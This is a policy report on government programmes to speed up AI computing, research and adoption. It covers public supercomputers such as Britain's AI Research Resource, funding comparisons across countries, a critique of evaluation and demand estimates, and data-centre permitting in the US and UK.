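# Government programmes to accelerate AI computing, research and deployment, and the case for and against them

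## What governments are trying to speed up, and by what means

An AI acceleration programme is a public initiative whose stated aim is to speed up or expand AI development, AI-based research or AI adoption. Japan and the United States each ran a large one in the 1980s. Most current programmes date from 2024 or later, and they are much broader. Governments in North America, Europe, Asia and the Gulf buy supercomputers, speed up planning approval for private data centres, pay scientists to work with AI, and push their own agencies to use it. Supporters expect economic growth, medical advances and a stronger position against rival countries. Critics worry mainly that safety oversight cannot keep up with AI at its present pace, let alone a faster one.

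### What limits AI progress

Developers make an AI model by training it. Computers run enormous amounts of text, images or other data through the model and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program, is called inference. Both training and inference need compute, which means computing power and the chips that supply it. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the research, says that the first and most compute-intensive stage of training occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It estimates the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million and projects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation.

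Computing use is usually measured in GPU-hours, each of which is one chip running for one hour. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2.788 million GPU-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported for its V3 model of December 2024. A thousand chips would need just under four months for that. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert figures to the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives an estimate that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, when chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million worldwide. In theory, OpenAI's chips could complete DeepSeek's 2.788 million GPU-hours in less than two hours, though no company would put all its chips on one job. Japan's public AI machine, ABCI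 3.0, has 6,128 GPUs of roughly H100 speed.

The electricity to run AI chips at this scale is hard to get. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, about the output of two nuclear reactors. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives waits of four to five years for Meta's Hyperion site, which is to exceed 1.5 gigawatts, and about two years for a major upgrade to a chip factory. A government that approves the money today may therefore wait years for the computing unless it can shorten these lead times.

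Researchers matter because they find ways to get more from the same chips. The *International AI Safety Report* cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. Finding those algorithms takes experiments that also need compute, and research and development accounts for most of AI companies' compute spending. Training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, and experts disagree over whether good data will run short.

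*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that where bottlenecks appear depends on how far plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of another. If AI agents can do only part of a researcher's job, for example, extra chips to run them add less and less unless the number of researchers grows as well. So far, advances in the best language models seem to have come mainly from more training compute, with only modest contributions from shared algorithms or a company's own techniques, according to *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026). Technical progress had its largest effects below that level, where it made existing abilities possible in smaller, cheaper models.

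A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. This definition has no fixed threshold, which is awkward when official duties or promises depend on it. For a voluntary US scheme of June 2026, the National Security Agency is to use a secret benchmark to decide which models qualify, according to Heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*.

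On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), under which federal agencies write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The change applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but not to old rules, contracts and grants (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The legal meaning is the same as before, though the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. The new term is easy to misread because AI companies use "superintelligence", in one word, for a mostly hypothetical system that surpasses human abilities. An "SI supercomputer" in a Department of Energy fact sheet is a supercomputer for AI. Usage is also inconsistent. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal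 agencies* (Giella, 2026) noted that half of the 12 projects in one Energy Department announcement on "Super Intelligence" still included the term "AI". California has told its own agencies to keep the old term.

### Three kinds of acceleration

"Speeding up AI" can mean making the best models improve sooner, spreading existing AI through the economy, or using AI to speed up other sciences. A programme can do any one of these without the other two.

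Stargate UAE is a one-gigawatt computing site in Abu Dhabi whose participants include the local company G42, OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. If developers train models on it, the site helps advance the frontier of AI. The United Arab Emirates runs a separate scheme, FedAI, to bring AI into government offices. Both appear in a survey of national strategies for ZDNet Korea by 김 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] AI 3강에 9.4조 쏟는 한국…경쟁국 전략은*.

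Singapore, by contrast, is trying to speed up deployment. An official of its Economic Development Board said in Seoul in November 2026 that Singapore was not a suitable place to develop frontier models, 김 reported. The country invites foreign AI companies to test products in its industries and then sell them abroad. If this succeeded, ports and banks would use more AI, but this would not make the best models more capable.

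GridFM 2.0, a project led by Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, is a good example of a government effort to speed up science with AI. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) describes a plan to simulate up to a billion electricity-grid scenarios in 24 hours. If it works, grid planners would benefit greatly, but it would not improve chatbots or increase their use in offices.

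Hopes for growth and new medicines rest mostly on adoption and on AI for science, whereas the gravest safety fears concern the frontier. A person can therefore favour one kind of acceleration and oppose another. The division is imperfect, though, because cheaper models below the frontier also lower the cost of misuse, as *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* acknowledges.

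### The means

Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, sort the policy instruments in 117 official documents into six modes: fund, facilitate, require, restrict, monitor and aspire. Acceleration relies chiefly on funding and facilitating, and on dropping requirements that already exist. In practice governments use these means:

- Public compute, which a government owns, funds or rents and then allocates to users by its own rules.
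- Faster permits and power for private data centres, such as expedited planning or priority for a grid connection. This can cost the treasury very little.
- Research funding. A $293 million call from the US Department of Energy in March 2026 drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks.
- Talent, through training, fellowships and visas. The same department announced $96 million for early-career researchers in October, along with a new graduate fellowship, as Graham (2026), in *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives*, reported.
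- Adoption drives. Britain has set aside £180 million so that the state can act as first customer for small AI companies. One of the first two suppliers, Doubleword, has 18 months to make models cheaper to run on the country's public computers.
- Lighter rules. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing "onerous regulations", in the words of the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

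Governments focus on a few of the things AI needs. Liu and Turobov break the AI supply chain into 137 elements, from helium to data-centre capacity. About a third of the references in the documents they study concern just four of these: state investment, standards bodies, rules on where data sits, and national datasets. A third of the elements are never mentioned. Policies tend to cover finished products but omit the materials, chip packaging and networking hardware they depend on. A programme could therefore pay for chips and then stall for lack of a part that nobody planned for.

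### The main programmes

Announcements often add public money and private pledges together, but the two are best listed separately, because a parliament can be held to a budget, while a company can drop an investment plan when its revenue disappoints. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that US federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, the government's programme of AI for science, by July 2026. The figure for Britain's support for its chip industry comes from Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026). The European, Chinese, Indian and Canadian sums are the official figures from the launch of each scheme.

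| Country | Programme and start | Means | Public money | Private pledges | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Genesis Mission, November 2025 | AI for science, public compute, talent | Over $5 billion | $2.5 billion in tools and computing from partners; outside Genesis, OpenAI's $500 billion investment plan | Stan; Department of Energy; *International AI Safety Report 2026* |
| United Kingdom | Sovereign AI fund and compute strategy, 2026 | Investment, public compute, talent, state as first customer | £500 million fund; £180 million procurement; £1.1 billion for chips | No figure | 김; Computer Weekly |
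| European Union | InvestAI, February 2025 | Investment, large shared data centres | €50 billion | €150 billion | Launch figures |
| China | State-backed AI industry fund, January 2025; "AI Plus", August 2025 | Investment, adoption targets | 60 billion yuan for the fund; no single total for AI Plus | No figure | Launch figures |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, March 2024 | Public compute, home-grown models, skills | About 104 billion rupees over five years | No figure | Launch figures |
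| South Korea | Science ministry's AI budget for 2027, passed December 2026 | Home-grown models, compute, industrial adoption | 9.4 trillion won for one year | No figure | 김 |
| Canada | Sovereign AI Compute Strategy, December 2024 | Public compute, subsidised access, support for private data centres | Up to C$2 billion | No figure | Launch figures |
| United Arab Emirates | Stargate UAE, May 2025 | One-gigawatt private data centre | No figure | No total at launch | 김 |

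These sums are not directly comparable, because South Korea's covers one year and India's covers five. Money described as "committed" is also not always new. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) describes reports that the Energy Department was diverting other research funds to Genesis, though the programme's director, Darío Gil, disputes them. Gil had also spent months asking Congress for more money, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026).

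South Korea's 9.4 trillion won is about £5.5 billion at the exchange rate in 김's article. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. With budgets of this size, few governments can advance frontier AI by buying chips. They can probably advance it more by speeding up what companies already want to build, and public money achieves more when spent on users and research fields that companies neglect.

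### Two precedents from the 1980s

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry opened a research institute, ICOT, to build what it called fifth-generation computers within ten years. The new machines were meant to reason rather than just calculate, drawing conclusions from stored facts on many processors at once, and the planners hoped they would eventually converse and translate. The ministry chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the machine searches for what follows from them. ICOT's engineers built working parallel machines and the software to run them. But by June 1992, when Andrew Pollack reviewed the project for the New York Times, it had cost more than $400 million and missed many of its goals, and Japan's computer industry did not want the technology. Ordinary workstations had improved so quickly that special-purpose hardware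 had lost most of its advantage. The ministry eventually gave the software away. Defenders pointed to the young engineers trained at ICOT, which was a real benefit but not the main one the ministry had funded the project to achieve.

Partly in response to Japan's announcement, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983. It spent about $1 billion on the initiative over ten years, according to Alex Roland and Philip Shiman's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002). DARPA wanted machine intelligence, and it tied the research to three military products: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an electronic co-pilot for the Air Force and a battle-management system for the Navy. It expected work on these products to drive the basic research forward on a schedule, but the research fell behind. In demonstrations the vehicle followed roads slowly, far short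 of what it would need to do on a battlefield. From 1987 new managers cut the AI work and shifted the emphasis to fast parallel computers. The initiative never produced the machine intelligence DARPA wanted, but the parallel computers succeeded. They gave American scientists better machines and contributed to the federal supercomputing programme that Congress approved in 1991.

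## Public supercomputers and who gets time on them

Universities have shared public supercomputers for decades, mostly for physics, chemistry and weather forecasting. Since about 2023 governments have built or rented similar machines for AI, because few universities can afford more than a small number of the chips that AI companies buy by the hundred thousand. Usually a government pays for a machine and picks a site. Researchers and companies then apply for time on it, reviewers choose among them, and each winner gets an allotment of GPU-hours to use within a few months. Any of these steps can go wrong, so a scheme's budget alone is a poor guide to how much research it produces.

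### Buying, borrowing and renting

Britain bought the machines for its AI Research Resource (AIRR), which began with £250 million and two supercomputers, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge (Salmon 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs*). Isambard-AI, much the larger of the two, cost £225 million and has 5,448 Nvidia chips of roughly H100 speed. The government chose Bristol in September 2023 and the full machine opened in July 2025, which is quick for public infrastructure. It stands in a prefabricated building on a science park, in a room about half the size of a tennis court (Olson 2026, *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*).

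Supercomputers become outdated, which is a drawback of owning one. Isambard-AI ranked eleventh in the world in November 2025 and fifteenth a year later, while Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th. The ranking uses a test of conventional high-precision arithmetic, and AI companies rarely enter their machines, so both would probably rank lower for AI work. In January 2026 the UK government put £36 million into the Cambridge site to make it six times as powerful. The government's *AI Research Resource* page now lists a newer Cambridge machine, Zenith, in place of Dawn.

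In its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), Britain's science department (DSIT) promised up to £2 billion for public computing and an AIRR twenty times as large by 2030. It also plans to rent cloud capacity and open a single portal for applications, according to the trade body techUK. By July 2026 it was looking for a host for another AIRR machine, as its *Expression of Interest* (2026) shows. Such plans can still fail at the funding stage. Labour ministers and their Conservative predecessors argued at length over whether anyone had allocated the money for a promised supercomputer in Edinburgh.

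The United States has mostly relied on existing supercomputers and company donations to give AI researchers computing time. Congress set up a task force in 2020 to plan a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The NAIRR Task Force (2023) wanted the resource to bring a broader range of people into AI research, including work on auditing and safety, and estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Congress did not provide the money. Instead, the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American university research, started a pilot in January 2024 using existing federal supercomputers and company gifts, including pledges of $30 million in technology from Nvidia and $20 million in cloud credits from Microsoft. By August 2025 the pilot had served more than 400 research teams.

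In 2025 the NSF invited bids to run a NAIRR Operations Center, which would turn the pilot into a lasting programme. The centre is to manage applications, support users and match them to machines. Its budget is up to $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. The task force had estimated that the coordinating body would need at least $55 million a year, excluding computing hardware. NAIRR users therefore depend on computing power that other agencies and companies are willing to lend. The Energy Department's new supercomputers for the Genesis Mission belong to a separate programme.

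The European Union and its member states buy supercomputers together through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which had selected 19 "AI factories" by October 2025. An AI factory is a new or upgraded supercomputer with staff who help companies and researchers use it. EuroHPC pays up to half the cost of the machine, and the host country's side pays the rest. Each allocates machine time in proportion to what it paid. A Spanish start-up can apply to EuroHPC for time on a computer in Finland, or to the Spanish authorities for time on the one in Barcelona.

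The Indian government owns very few of the GPUs it offers. Under the IndiaAI Mission, it held tenders in which private cloud companies bid a price per GPU-hour. It listed the winners' chips on a common portal and pays up to 40 per cent of an approved user's bill. By late 2025 the portal listed about 38,000 GPUs at an average of roughly 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour after subsidy. The mission set aside about 46 billion of its 104 billion rupees for computing.

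With this approach, nobody has to wait for a building, and the cloud companies bear the risk that their chips go out of date. Users also pay something, which discourages them from asking for hours they don't need. But a student with no grant may find even 65 rupees an hour too much, and the state owns no machine when the subsidy ends.

### From application to GPU-hours

Most of the grants are small. The table converts the upper limit of each entry-level route into the number of chips it would keep running continuously for three months. The AIRR limits come from UKRI (2025), the British research funder, and UK government guidance. The AI factory limits are those EuroHPC set when it opened the routes in 2025.

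| Route | Intended users | Maximum GPU-hours | Chips running for three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI factories, Playground | Companies new to supercomputers | 5,000 | 2 |
| AIRR, Gateway | Researchers and companies testing an idea | 10,000 | 5 |
| AIRR, Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | 20,000 | 9 |
| AI factories, Fast Lane | Companies with some experience | 50,000 | 23 |

For bigger projects, EuroHPC has a "Large Scale" route, which covers anything above 50,000 GPU-hours, and AIRR has one called Innovator. Subsidy law applies to companies on the Innovator route because free computing is a form of state aid. For some kinds of work, UKRI limits the subsidy to 45 per cent for a small company and 25 per cent for a large one. All AIRR projects must take place in Britain and aim to benefit the country.

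It is hard for reviewers to favour both newcomers and experienced applicants. When the UK government ran a pilot call for time on Isambard-AI in mid-2025, applicants answered 17 questions. They had to have done frontier AI research on GPUs before, and to show that their progress was "limited by scale of compute, not expertise". These rules are sensible for getting results quickly, but they exclude the people the American task force most wanted to reach.

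Governments also have to decide whether to spread computing time across many projects or concentrate it on a few. Isambard-AI can supply at most about 48 million GPU-hours a year. In its first year it supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. If every chip had run without a break, the average project would have had 48,000 GPU-hours, or between five and six chips for the year. India took the second approach with Sarvam AI, a start-up it chose in April 2025 to build a large language model for Indian languages. Sarvam was to get 4,096 H100s for six months, which is up to 18 million GPU-hours, or as much as 1,800 of AIRR's largest Gateway grants.

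Researchers who get time on a supercomputer may also not use it well. In SHAREing's *Discussion with AI community on barrier to adopting large shared resources*, British research-computing specialists remarked that AI researchers make little use of large shared machines. Many prefer to buy their own hardware, even when it is weaker and will sit idle much of the time. One suggested reason is that most tutorials assume a single user with full control of the computer, whereas a supercomputer queues jobs to run later. The evidence is anecdotal, but this unfamiliarity would explain why EuroHPC pays for support staff as well as chips.

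### The gigafactories

In July 2026 the EU opened a call for bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories", with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from private investors. Bidding closed on 12 November, and the EU expects to announce the winners in early 2027. If all seven go ahead with the full public funding and the minimum private investment, each will have a little over €4 billion on average. In 2025 the European Commission described a gigafactory as a site with around 100,000 advanced AI chips. JUPITER, the German machine that opened in September 2025 as Europe's most powerful public supercomputer, has about 24,000.

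Funding affects who gets computing time. An ordinary AI factory can offer time for free because taxpayers have covered the cost. Investors who provide two-thirds of a gigafactory's funding will want paying customers, and public bodies can expect to control only part of the capacity. How much research the scheme supports will depend heavily on how many hours the contracts reserve for research and at what price.

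The call has also led to a dispute over access for non-European cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70 per cent of the European cloud market. The case for letting them in is that they have run sites of this size before, and a tenant like Microsoft would make it far easier to raise €20 billion. Opponents want Europe to depend less on foreign suppliers, and they see little sense in subsidising companies that already dominate the market. They can also point to the American CLOUD Act of 2018, which lets US authorities demand data that an American company controls, even when it stores the data abroad. A compromise could allow foreign tenants but require European owners. That would keep the building under European control, but a foreign tenant with a long lease might still take most of the chips.

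### What the evaluation of AIRR found

AIRR is the best studied of these programmes. The British government hired the consultancy London Economics to evaluate it, under a contract worth about £265,000 according to Stotles' contract notice *PS24280*. The evaluation, published in November 2026, is a baseline for later studies to compare with. It covers the setup of the two machines and their first period of operation.

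London Economics considered the launch of AIRR a success and called its speed "remarkable", Salmon reported. Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. In a survey, the vast majority of users said the benefits outweighed the time and effort of getting access. About two-fifths of users credited AIRR with new products, services or other innovations.

These answers show that people use the machines and are glad to have them, but they are much weaker evidence of how much AIRR added. Users got expensive computing for free, so few were likely to say that applying wasn't worth the effort. "Innovation" can also mean anything from a slightly better script to a new drug. Most importantly, users can only guess what would have happened without the grant. A better test would compare applicants who narrowly got time with those who narrowly missed out, looking at what each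 group had published or sold two or three years later.

London Economics found that capacity had been sufficient during the period it studied, but that demand now appeared "constrained by system capacity", mainly because the government had started to give time to start-ups through its Sovereign AI fund. In three months the fund received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). Isambard-AI would need about 17 months to supply that much, even if it had no other users. Some of the requested hours are surely padding, because the time is free. The fund still doubled the start-ups' allocation in June 2026. Unless new machines such as Zenith provide the extra hours, universities will have fewer to use.

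### Six pounds back for every pound

A companion report to the evaluation gives a central estimate of £6 in economic returns for every £1 of public spending. This estimate covers Britain's AI computing investments more broadly, not Isambard-AI alone. The government has planned much of that investment for the years up to 2030, so the estimate is bound to rest largely on forecasts rather than measured benefits.

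An earlier study, London Economics' *The scientific and economic impacts of ARCHER2, the UK’s national supercomputer* (2026), valued an older machine in Edinburgh that scientists use for conventional simulation. It estimated the benefits at £4.2 billion over five years, or £8.30 for each public pound. The costs were £100 million for the computer and £400 million in research funding, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Supercomputer delivers £8 for every £1 spent*. Academic research accounts for £3.7 billion of the benefits, or nearly 90 per cent.

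The £3.7 billion estimate for ARCHER2 depends almost entirely on how one values academic research. In its studies of universities, London Economics has usually multiplied research funding by an average return taken from earlier economic work. If it did the same for ARCHER2, the figure mainly reflects the general value of British research, and would be much the same whether the machine's users had made great discoveries or none. This method is reasonable when nothing better is available, but a minister can't use it to decide whether the next £100 million should go to a supercomputer or to more scientists, because it measures the return on public money as a whole without separating what each contributed.

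The comparison case matters just as much. According to UKRI (2026), London Economics compared ARCHER2 with both business as usual and a "do-nothing" scenario with no national supercomputer of this kind, which gives the total benefit of having one. Doing nothing is an unrealistic alternative for AI, because without AIRR some researchers would have rented cloud time or bought a few GPUs, and others would have run a smaller experiment. In a survey by the consultancy Technopolis, almost half of users already got their computing from local or private clusters.

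If half the work credited to public machines would have happened anyway, the estimated return of £6 for each £1 spent falls to £3. The spending would still break even if five-sixths of the work would have happened anyway. Public AI computing could therefore be a good investment even if the estimate is badly inflated. But this reasoning assumes that the research itself has been valued correctly, which can't be confirmed from the user survey. Two-fifths of users reported an innovation, but no one has yet checked what those innovations earned.

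### The demand figures

Technopolis also estimated how much AI computing Britain uses, but this time its numbers look wrong. Salmon reported that it put current demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year, rising to 1.1 trillion by 2031. With 8,760 hours in a year, meeting current demand would take 3.8 to 4.6 million H100s running continuously.

By Epoch AI's figures, that is around a fifth of all the AI computing power that chipmakers sold worldwide by the end of 2025, and more than twice what OpenAI had for its hundreds of millions of users. At OpenAI's ratio of power to chips, British demand would need 4 to 5 gigawatts. Yet all of Britain's data centres, including those not used for AI, total 2.4 gigawatts, according to Electric Insights' *Britain's AI ambitions depend on the grid*. Some British demand runs on computers abroad, as when a London law firm uses ChatGPT, but this can hardly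 explain such a large total.

The forecast for 2031 implies about 126 million H100 chips, which would draw about 140 gigawatts at today's efficiency. Britain's electricity demand peaks at less than 50 gigawatts. Chips will become more efficient, but even a fivefold improvement would leave AI using more than half of that peak. Modelling for the UK government gives a load of up to 13.6 gigawatts by 2035.

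The way Technopolis gathered its data suggests how this could happen. The government had commissioned a "bottom-up demand analysis" (Contracts Finder, 2025), which starts with individual users and scales up to the country. Part of the evidence came from an open questionnaire, Technopolis and London Economics' *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, which asked for one response per organisation on current and expected use of high-performance computing for AI. techUK's *Call for input* invited anyone who used such computing, or expected to, to take part. People who answer an open call are likely to be heavy users, so applying their average to the many organisations that never answered can easily make the total ten times too high. Confusing the hours people use with the hours they would like to have would also inflate the total.

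Similar doubts apply to the finding that national programmes meet about 15 per cent of Britain's demand for advanced computing. Fifteen per cent of 33 to 40 billion H100-hours is 5 to 6 billion, and Isambard-AI and Dawn together could supply perhaps 55 million, about a hundredth of that. The 15 per cent therefore cannot be a share of those hours. It is more likely an average of what respondents said about where their computing came from, in which a small university lab may count for as much as a large company. Technopolis warned that the survey probably over-represents people who use national facilities. The figure is still useful as a measure of how widely people depend on public computing, as is the figure for academics alone, who get just under a third of their computing from national machines. The public share of all AI computing in Britain must be far smaller than 15 per cent.

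There is still real demand for AIRR. Start-ups requested 67 million GPU-hours in their applications, and that figure is a much safer basis for deciding how many chips to buy.

### Beside the private data centres

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's chips had about 300 times the computing power of Isambard-AI. Meta's planned Hyperion site alone could hold well over a million H100-equivalents, or around 250 Isambard-AIs, if its ratio of chips to power matches OpenAI's. *UK public-sector AI compute* (2026) makes a similar comparison using Epoch AI's data on frontier data centres, and rightly describes it as an order-of-magnitude contrast, since outside researchers have no right to use the private sites.

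The planned expansions will not close this gap. An AIRR twenty times its 2025 size would have over 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a tenth of what OpenAI had in 2025. A European gigafactory with 100,000 of the newest chips would have more computing power, because each of these chips is as powerful as several H100s. But many users would share that one site, and they would be competing with companies that can put most of their chips on a few projects.

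Public machines are too small to train a frontier model or to run most experiments on how models behave as they approach frontier scale. The largest training runs need far more chips than Isambard-AI's 5,448.

Public supercomputers can do more than the ratio suggests. In three weeks, Isambard-AI could in principle supply the GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3, which was among the best openly available models when it came out. DeepSeek's figure leaves out earlier failed attempts and trial runs, so the whole project would take longer. Specialised scientific models need far less computing. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on hardware it compared to 100 to 200 GPUs running for a few weeks. According to the UK government, chemists at the University of Liverpool have used Isambard-AI to search through 68 million chemical combinations for cleaner industrial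 reactions. Researchers can also download an open model that a company has spent millions training, then adapt it, test it or study how it works inside, often on a few dozen chips or fewer.

A public machine the size of Isambard-AI can run one DeepSeek-sized project or a great many of these smaller ones, which have to wait while the large one runs. Olson thinks Britain could realistically aim for AI good enough for a bank or an oil company to fall back on if it loses access to an American model. Building that would take a few very large grants, but the British entry routes, with limits of 10,000 and 20,000 GPU-hours, suit the smaller projects much better.

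## Permits, land and electricity for private data centres

Governments can also add compute by shortening the time companies wait for data centre permits and electricity. The drawbacks mostly affect people who live near the data centres or share a power grid with them.

### Why a data centre takes years to open

A developer needs land, planning consent, sometimes an environmental review, a grid connection, enough power stations to supply it, a building and chips. Much of this can happen at the same time, so the opening date depends on the slowest step, which is usually electricity. Speeding up any other step does not bring that date forward. The building can go up quickly. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened a supercomputer in Memphis, Tennessee, after 122 days of work. It took over an empty factory, and it brought in mobile gas turbines because the grid could not yet supply enough power.

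Governments have the most control over permits and environmental reviews. An environmental impact statement, the most thorough kind of US federal environmental review, took 4.5 years on average between 2010 and 2018, according to the White House's Council on Environmental Quality. Congress set a two-year limit in 2023, but many data centres on private land don't need an impact statement, so the limit does little to speed up their approval.

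Regulators can also move a project up the queue for grid connections, but this delays others unless somebody builds new lines as well. New power stations wait in a separate queue. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that those that opened in the United States in 2023 had typically applied to connect about five years earlier. Governments can do least about the supply of equipment. Large gas turbines and transformers have waiting lists of several years, and faster permits for data centres do not increase the supply of chips.

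### The American order of July 2025

*Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, is the main US measure. It applies to data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new electrical load for AI. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, 100 megawatts would run about 90,000 H100-equivalents, or some 16 Isambard-AIs.

The order also covers things data centres depend on, such as power lines, gas pipelines, power stations and chip factories. These projects qualify if they add more than 100 megawatts of load, if the sponsor commits at least $500 million, or if they protect national security. Any of four cabinet secretaries can also designate a project as qualifying. The order lists gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal as power sources, but not wind or solar.

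Qualifying projects get help of several kinds:

- **Less environmental review.** Federal agencies must look for "categorical exclusions", which are types of action that normally do little environmental harm and so need no detailed study, and must write new ones for these projects.
- **Money.** The Commerce Department is to offer loans, grants, tax incentives or promises to buy a project's output. Federal funding can itself trigger an environmental review, but the order presumes that it does not if it covers less than half of the cost. A $10 billion project could therefore take $4.9 billion without triggering a review on that ground. The order did not come with any new money.
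- **A public timetable.** Projects can enter FAST-41, a process from a 2015 law in which agencies agree on dates for all their decisions and publish them. Developers still need the same permits.
- **Shared wildlife and wetland approvals.** Agencies are to assess the effects of common construction work on endangered species once for the next ten years, instead of site by site. The order also told the Army to review its general permits for building in wetlands.
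- **Federal land.** The Energy, Interior and Defense departments are to offer sites.

The wetlands change was small. In January 2026 the Army Corps of Engineers added data centres to the examples in its general permit for commercial buildings. It kept the half-acre limit on damage and the requirement to notify the Corps first, according to Sidley's *U.S. Army Corps of Engineers Finalizes 2026 Nationwide Permit Reissuance and Modifications* (2026). The examples were never a complete list, so data centres could probably have used the permit already. In *Army Corps Reissues Fast‑Track Permits That Endanger Streams and Wetlands*, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, nevertheless objected to "a new shortcut for data centers".

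### What had come of it by late 2026

In July 2025 the Department of Energy picked four of its sites for private data centres: Paducah, Savannah River, Oak Ridge and Idaho National Laboratory. It later added a fifth, a former uranium enrichment plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. The department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes the plans for Paducah, and NNSA (2026), the agency that runs Savannah River, describes the plans there. Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, reported that the department was scaling back its data-centre investment at the Tennessee site. *Route 23, Ohio*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), covers Portsmouth using company filings and satellite pictures.

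| Site | Planned data centre | Planned power supply | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | 10 GW | About 9 GW of gas | Land cleared, no foundations (November) |
| Paducah, Kentucky | 1.8 GW | 2 GW of gas, up to 2.6 GW of batteries | Power contract awaiting state approval (July); completion expected in 2031 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | 1 GW | About 2 GW, first gas and later nuclear | Lease talks with one developer (July) |
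| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | No size set | None | Department turned down all proposals for now (August) |

None of these sites had a working data centre. The first data centre to enter the FAST-41 fast track was on private land, a two-building extension to a campus near Richmond, Virginia, where the developer QTS already had four buildings running. The Permitting Council (2026) announced that QTS joined in April 2026 and expects to start construction by January 2028, up to 21 months later.

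Portsmouth entered FAST-41 in June. Its developer is SB Energy, part of the Japanese group SoftBank, and OpenAI has agreed to lease about 8 of the 10 gigawatts. SB Energy's permit applications cover more than 1,000 acres of private land around the old enrichment plant, so the first buildings may not stand on federal land (Forster, 2026, *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus*). OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, mainly from the existing grid. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SB Energy told investors that the local power lines have spare capacity partly because the plant closed. That capacity may be worth more to the company than the government's land.

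On 3 December 2026 Trump signed a broader permitting law that tightens deadlines for federal reviews, gives developers more protection against lawsuits and reduces states' power to block projects over water quality. Experts expect it to speed up work on the transmission lines that data centres need, but the great majority of data-centre projects are on private land and need state and local permission, according to Liu, Thornton and Stock (2026), in *Data Center Opponents Won't Be Thwarted by New US Permitting Law*.

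### Britain's AI Growth Zones

An AI Growth Zone is an area where the British government promises data centres faster planning decisions and better access to power. The government named the first, Culham in Oxfordshire, in January 2025 and opened applications for others that April. Applicants generally had to show a route to a 500-megawatt grid connection. Slaughter and May's *The UK formalises pathway for AI Growth Zones designation* called this a high bar. One such site would equal about a fifth of the combined capacity of Britain's existing data centres.

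The UK government's November 2025 policy paper *Delivering AI Growth Zones* called grid connection the "single biggest blocker". The government plans to give priority projects the capacity that other applicants free up, and to reserve capacity for them at particular points on the network. It is also changing planning law so that developers of large data centres can apply to national government instead of the local council.

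Zones in areas with surplus wind power get cheaper electricity. Baker McKenzie's *UK Government Policy Paper Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2026) lists discounts of £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in north-east England. The government estimates that a 500-megawatt site would save up to £80 million a year, which matches the Scottish discount for a site running at about three-quarters of full load. At that load, the same site in the north-east would save about £47 million. The logic is reasonable, because the grid operator often pays Scottish wind farms to switch off when the lines to England are full, and a nearby data centre could use that power.

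There is little sign yet of faster approvals. South Oxfordshire, the district that includes Culham, granted one relevant planning permission in 2025, down from five in 2024, according to Data Centre Review's *AI Growth Zones yet to accelerate planning activity, FOI data suggests*. But this is a tiny sample from one district, and most of 2025 had passed before the government published its grid and price measures. Some developers may have held back applications until they knew the terms.

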